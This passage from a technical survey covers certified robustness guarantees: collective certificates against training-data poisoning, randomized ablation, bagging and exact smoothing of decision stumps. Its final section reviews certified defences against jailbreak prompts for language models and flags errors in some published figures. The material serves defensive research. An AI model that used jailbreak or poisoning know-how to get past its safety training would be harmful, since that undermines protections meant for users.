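| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 10 | 82.46 | 83.27 | 83.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5 | 58.64 | 59.85 | 61.47 |
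| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 47.05 | 48.48 | 51.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 20 | 30.08 | 30.30 | 33.38 |

The theoretically weaker batch method usually gave better guarantees because the solver could not finish the whole test set for either dataset. Without batches, the guarantee on CIFAR-10 grew only logarithmically with solving time. Two-class problems were much easier, and the solver found exact answers for 10,000 test inputs within 100 seconds on two tabular datasets. On one of these, a dataset of electricity prices, the collective certificate for 20 models and three changes raised certified accuracy from 75.4% to 76.1%. This recovered about a third of the correct predictions that the separate certificates had counted as lost.

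### Collective certificates for language models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* adapts Chen and colleagues' program to ensembles of 20 language models, with 100 prompts in each batch. One measure is the share of prompts for which poisoning cannot change the first token of the answer. For the model Gemma2-2B and five changes, this share was 45.2% with separate half-gap certificates, 54.4% with the collective certificate, and 90.6% with a run-off election and separate certificates. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens can scatter the first-round votes, so the run-off's second round probably has more to recover than in image classification.

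However, the collective version can certify too much because, for each prompt, it checks only whether the second-place token can overtake the winner. Suppose seven models give three votes to A, two to B and two to C, and ties count against A. If the attacker moves one of B's votes to C, then C ties with A and wins. A program that checks only B would treat this attack as harmless.

The paper reports a far larger gain for a second guarantee, that poisoning cannot make the model produce a particular harmful token. With nine changes, the share of protected prompts for Gemma2-2B rose from 26.2% to 95.5%. This is surprising because an attacker who controls nine of the 20 models should be able to use them against many prompts at once. The printed program also lets the attacker exploit only models that already vote for the harmful token, while the proof treats those models as useless to the attacker.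 The 95.5% figure is not reliable evidence of what collective certification can achieve until someone checks the code against the proof.

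## Certifying when the votes are sampled

All the certifiers described so far can count every vote because a patch defence makes at most about a thousand ablated copies and a partition ensemble has a fixed set of models. Randomized ablation, the older defence that hides random features, has far too many possible copies to count every vote, so its certifier has to estimate the votes from a sample.

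### Randomized ablation

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) introduced this defence against attackers who may alter a few features anywhere in the input. Each ablated copy keeps h of the d features and replaces the rest with a null value, and every set of h features is equally likely. The prediction is the label with the most votes over all C(d, h) copies.

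Suppose the attacker alters r features. A copy that contains none of them looks the same as before, so its vote can't change. There are C(d − r, h) such copies. The share of copies that contain at least one altered feature is therefore

q(r) = 1 − C(d − r, h) / C(d, h).

This overlap probability, q(r), is the attack budget as a share of all votes, so no label's share can rise or fall by more than q(r).

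For example, an input with ten features has C(10, 2) = 45 copies that keep two features each:

| Altered features | Copies without an altered feature | Copies with at least one | q(r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 9 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 28 | 17 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 21 | 24 | 0.53 |

A label with 35 of the 45 votes keeps at least 26 after one alteration, which is more than half, so it still wins. After two alterations it may have only 18.

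Levine and Feizi certify the leading label if p − q(r) > 1/2, where p is a lower confidence bound on its vote share. They also prove a version of the global margin rule, which requires the leading label to beat every other label by more than 2q(r). This rule can do better when the votes are scattered among many labels, but its confidence bounds are looser because they must hold for all the labels at once.

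The first condition can never hold once q(r) reaches one half, however good the voter is. On ImageNet, copies that keep 1,000 of 50,176 pixels allow a guarantee of at most 34 pixels. Among the images that Levine and Feizi certified for the correct label, the median guarantee was 33, so for most of them a better voter could add no more than one pixel. Hiding more pixels would raise the limit but make the copies harder to classify. These were the best settings:

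| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median guarantee over all test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

A concurrent defence by Lee and colleagues filled the hidden pixels with random colours, without marking which pixels were genuine. Its median guarantee was 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet.

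### How much the sampling loses

Levine and Feizi's certifier classifies 1,000 randomly ablated copies of an image to find the leading label, then 10,000 new ones to bound that label's share of the votes. It needs new copies because the sample used to choose the leading label tends to overstate that label's true share. The bound comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate confidence limits for a proportion. At 95% confidence per image, up to 5% of certificates could be wrong on average.

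The gap between the observed share and its lower bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples. Suppose 90% of the sampled copies of an MNIST image vote for the leading label, with 45 pixels kept. The formula gives these guarantees:

| Sampled copies | Lower bound on the share | Certified pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.6% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 88.3% | 8 |
| 10,000 | 89.5% | 8 |
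| 100,000 | 89.8% | 8 |

Eight pixels require a share above 87.8% and nine require 91.4%, so more samples would not improve the guarantee for this image. Similarly, when Levine and Feizi repeated their MNIST and ImageNet tests with 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, the median guarantees stayed the same.

The certificate applies to an ideal classifier that counts the vote of every ablated copy of the input. The classifier in use counts only a sample of them, so it may abstain or occasionally choose the wrong label if an attack leaves two labels almost tied.

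### Bounding several rivals together

For top-k predictions, *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-K Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations* gives a certificate in which the rivals share the votes an attacker can change. In the example with 45 copies, suppose the true label has 35 votes and two rivals have five each. Two altered features affect 17 copies, which could leave the true label with 18 votes. Either rival alone could reach 22, so a test that considers the rivals separately, allowing each all 17 votes, gives no top-2 certificate. But the rivals can have at most 10 + 17 = 27 votes between them, and they would need 36 for both to tie with the true label. The joint test therefore certifies two altered features, and the separate test only one.

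In general, let p be the lower bound on the true label's share. Take the k strongest rivals, and let S(t) be the sum of the upper bounds for the t weakest of them. The true label stays in the top k if

p − q(r) > [S(t) + q(r)] / t for at least one t from 1 to k.

The right side is the highest average share those t rivals could reach. If the true label's lowest share is above that average, at least one of them must have a smaller share than the true label. With t = 1, the condition is the pairwise test with its inflated budget.

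Multiplying both sides by t turns the condition into a requirement that the t rivals' combined shortfall exceed q(r), which is the least-cost calculation in another form. The best choice of t includes exactly the rivals that still trail. CostCert applied the same reasoning to patches three years later. It also takes into account which copies a patch covers, whereas the calculation here has to assume that every affected copy had voted for the true label.

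The certificate is called almost tight because a certifier that knows only the bounds on the vote shares could guarantee at most one more altered feature. If more features are altered than that, some model consistent with the same bounds drops the true label from the top k or leaves it tied. For k = 1, such a certifier could not guarantee any more features than the certificate does. For larger k, the proof leaves a possible gap of one feature because vote shares come in steps of 1/C(d, h), so the worst-case model cannot always match the bounds exactly.

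The certifier finds the certified number of features by binary search. This works because q(r) rises with r, so if the condition fails at one value of r, it also fails at every larger value. About 16 tests are enough for an ImageNet image. The confidence bounds must hold for every label at once, so the certifier divides the permitted failure probability by the number of labels.

The experiments used 100,000 copies per image, a failure probability of 0.1% and 500 test images from each dataset. With five altered pixels, certified top-1 accuracy was 60.8% on ImageNet and 63.6% on CIFAR-10, and certified top-3 accuracy was 69.2% and 78.0%. An earlier top-3 certificate based on Gaussian noise, converted to count altered pixels, reached 9.0% on ImageNet and 0.4% on CIFAR-10. This comparison mainly shows the advantage of hiding pixels over adding noise. The experiments don't include a pairwise top-3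 test on the same votes, so they don't show how much the joint treatment contributed.

### Bagging with random samples

The counterpart for training data is ordinary bagging, which Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, showed to be certifiable without any modification. Each model trains on h examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the n available. A sample misses r altered examples with probability (1 − r/n)ʰ, so the prediction is safe if the leading label's share exceeds the runner-up's by more than

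2 × [1 − (1 − r/n)ʰ].

Half this lead is enough against an attacker who only deletes examples, because a deletion removes samples that favour the true label without creating new ones for a rival. Jia and colleagues prove that the result is tight if nothing is known about the training method, which may be random.

Here each sampled vote requires a trained model, so Jia and colleagues used 1,000 models instead of 100,000 copies. The same models serve all the test inputs, and the certifier divides the allowed failure probability among those inputs. With 10,000 test images, the chance that any certificate is wrong is at most 0.1%. This strict standard reduces the guarantee only slightly. For samples of 100 examples from MNIST's 60,000, a unanimous vote of 1,000 models certifies a prediction against 393 altered examples, compared with 414 if the true vote were known to be unanimous.

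With that sample size, bagging certified 91.1% of MNIST test images against 100 altered, inserted or deleted examples. Deep Partition Aggregation with 1,200 models certified slightly more, 92.1%, but only against 100 insertions or deletions, which cover 50 alterations. The two experiments also used different networks.

Jia and colleagues' guarantee covers the average over all possible samples, which suits a defender who draws them at random after the poisoning. Chen and colleagues analyse samples that are already fixed, so an attacker who knows them can pick the images that occur in the most samples. They find that changes to five well-chosen CIFAR-10 images can defeat 50 models trained on 1,000 images each, although by the formula above, five alterations affect fewer than 10% of all possible samples.

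### The cost of 100,000 evaluations

Sampling is much slower than a deterministic vote. In the experiments of *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Feature Partition Aggregation certified predictions hundreds or thousands of times faster than randomized ablation with 100,000 copies:

| Dataset | Models in the partition | Speed-up over randomized ablation |
|---|---|---|
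| MNIST | 60 | 235 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 115 | 743 times |
| Ames | 21 | 1,082 times |
| Weather | 21 | 3,134 times |

On Weather, the time per prediction fell from 0.31 seconds to 0.1 milliseconds. On the two tabular tasks, partition ensembles were also 18 and 60 times faster to train, because they could use decision trees instead of models trained on ablated inputs.

Most recent attempts to reduce the computation needed for sampling concern randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise. *RRISE* (2026) puts the computation for certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) uses confidence sequences, bounds that remain valid however often the certifier checks them. The certifier can therefore stop as soon as it has enough samples to decide whether an input passes, and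 the number it needs is optimal for this task. The method should carry over to randomized ablation, which estimates vote shares in the same way.

Certification can use far fewer passes if the guarantee is weakened. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a quick test, such as whether the model's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set using clean examples so that, on average over future inputs, there is at most a 5% chance that the test approves a prediction that an attack has changed. On ImageNet, this reduced the total from 2,000 passes per image to 51, while the share of certified images fell from 70.1% to 56.1%. If the certifier falls back on full sampling whenever the quick test rejects an image, it certifies 72.4% of images but uses an average of 829 passes. Either way,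 the guarantee holds only on average over inputs, so it does not protect any particular one.

Verifying the network itself avoids both sampling and voting. *CoVerD*, a verifier for attacks on a few pixels, covers every possible set of altered pixels with larger sets and checks each larger set with a method that bounds the network's outputs. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) speeds up CoVerD, but the experiments still allowed up to five hours per image.

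### Decision stumps, where sampling is unnecessary

For some simple models, a certifier can compute the vote shares exactly. A decision stump compares one feature with a threshold and returns one of two scores. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, average the scores of many stumps to choose between two classes, and smooth the result by adding random noise to the input instead of hiding features. Their algorithm works as follows:

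1. Combine all the stumps that use the same feature. Their total score is constant on each of several intervals of that feature.
2. Calculate the probability that the noisy feature falls in each interval.
3. Process the features one at a time, keeping a table of the probability of every possible total score.

If P(i, t) is the probability that the first i features give a total of t, then

P(i, t) = the sum, over intervals j of feature i, of Pr(interval j) × P(i − 1, t − score of j).

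This works because the noise is independent for each feature. To keep the table small, Horváth and colleagues round the scores to a grid, typically of 100 steps, when they build the model. The result is exact for the rounded model.

Suppose three features each contribute a score of 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and 0 otherwise:

| Features processed | Total 0 | Total 1 | Total 2 | Total 3 |
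|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.72 | – |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.092 | 0.398 | 0.504 |

A total of 2 or 3 gives the first class, so its exact vote share is 0.902. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a known formula converts this share into a guarantee against any change shorter than about 1.29σ.

Computing exact shares helps more with Gaussian noise than in randomized ablation, because the guarantee keeps growing as the share approaches 1. Even 100,000 unanimous samples show only that the share is above 99.993%, which limits the guarantee to about 3.8σ. In a test on the handwritten digits 1 and 5, the exact calculation raised the average guarantee by 33.1% over sampling and took 0.6 milliseconds per image. On the digits 2 and 6, certified accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 23.0% for an earlier method that bounded the stumps' worst-case output.

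Horváth and colleagues also certify changes to categorical features, such as a person's occupation. They calculate the largest effect of changing each one, without adding noise to it, and sum the r largest effects. On the census dataset Adult, balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 77.5% without an attack. Certified balanced accuracy was 66.0% with one categorical feature changed and 51.4% with two.

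The table could be adapted to randomized ablation by also recording how many features a copy has kept so far, although Horváth and colleagues did not test this. The method doesn't extend to neural networks, whose outputs are not sums of separate contributions from each feature. It also cannot handle general ensembles of deeper decision trees.

### Randomly ablated prompts

Researchers have begun to apply sampled ablation to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model ignore its safety training. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide random tokens in 100,000 copies of the user's prompt and take a vote between refusing and complying. With 70% of the tokens kept, the success rate of one strong attack on Llama-3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. They also report a certified guarantee against 14.6 altered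 tokens on average.

The certified figure cannot be right, because if each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a single altered token appears in 70% of the copies, enough to reverse even a unanimous vote. The error is in the printed theorem, which requires a lead of more than 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the share of copies without an altered token. The proof gives 2(1 − ρ) instead, which is 1.4 for one altered token, and no lead can exceed 1. If each copy keeps only 10% of the tokens, the correct condition could cover up to six altered tokens, but at that setting the model scored only 34.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 67.9% at the recommended setting.

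*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) certifies SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in copies of the prompt. The certificate calculates how many of the changes are likely to fall within the attacker's added text, and assumes that the jailbreak rarely works once a certain number of characters there have changed. The defender has to estimate that number from known attacks, so the guarantee does not cover a new attack that tolerates more changes.
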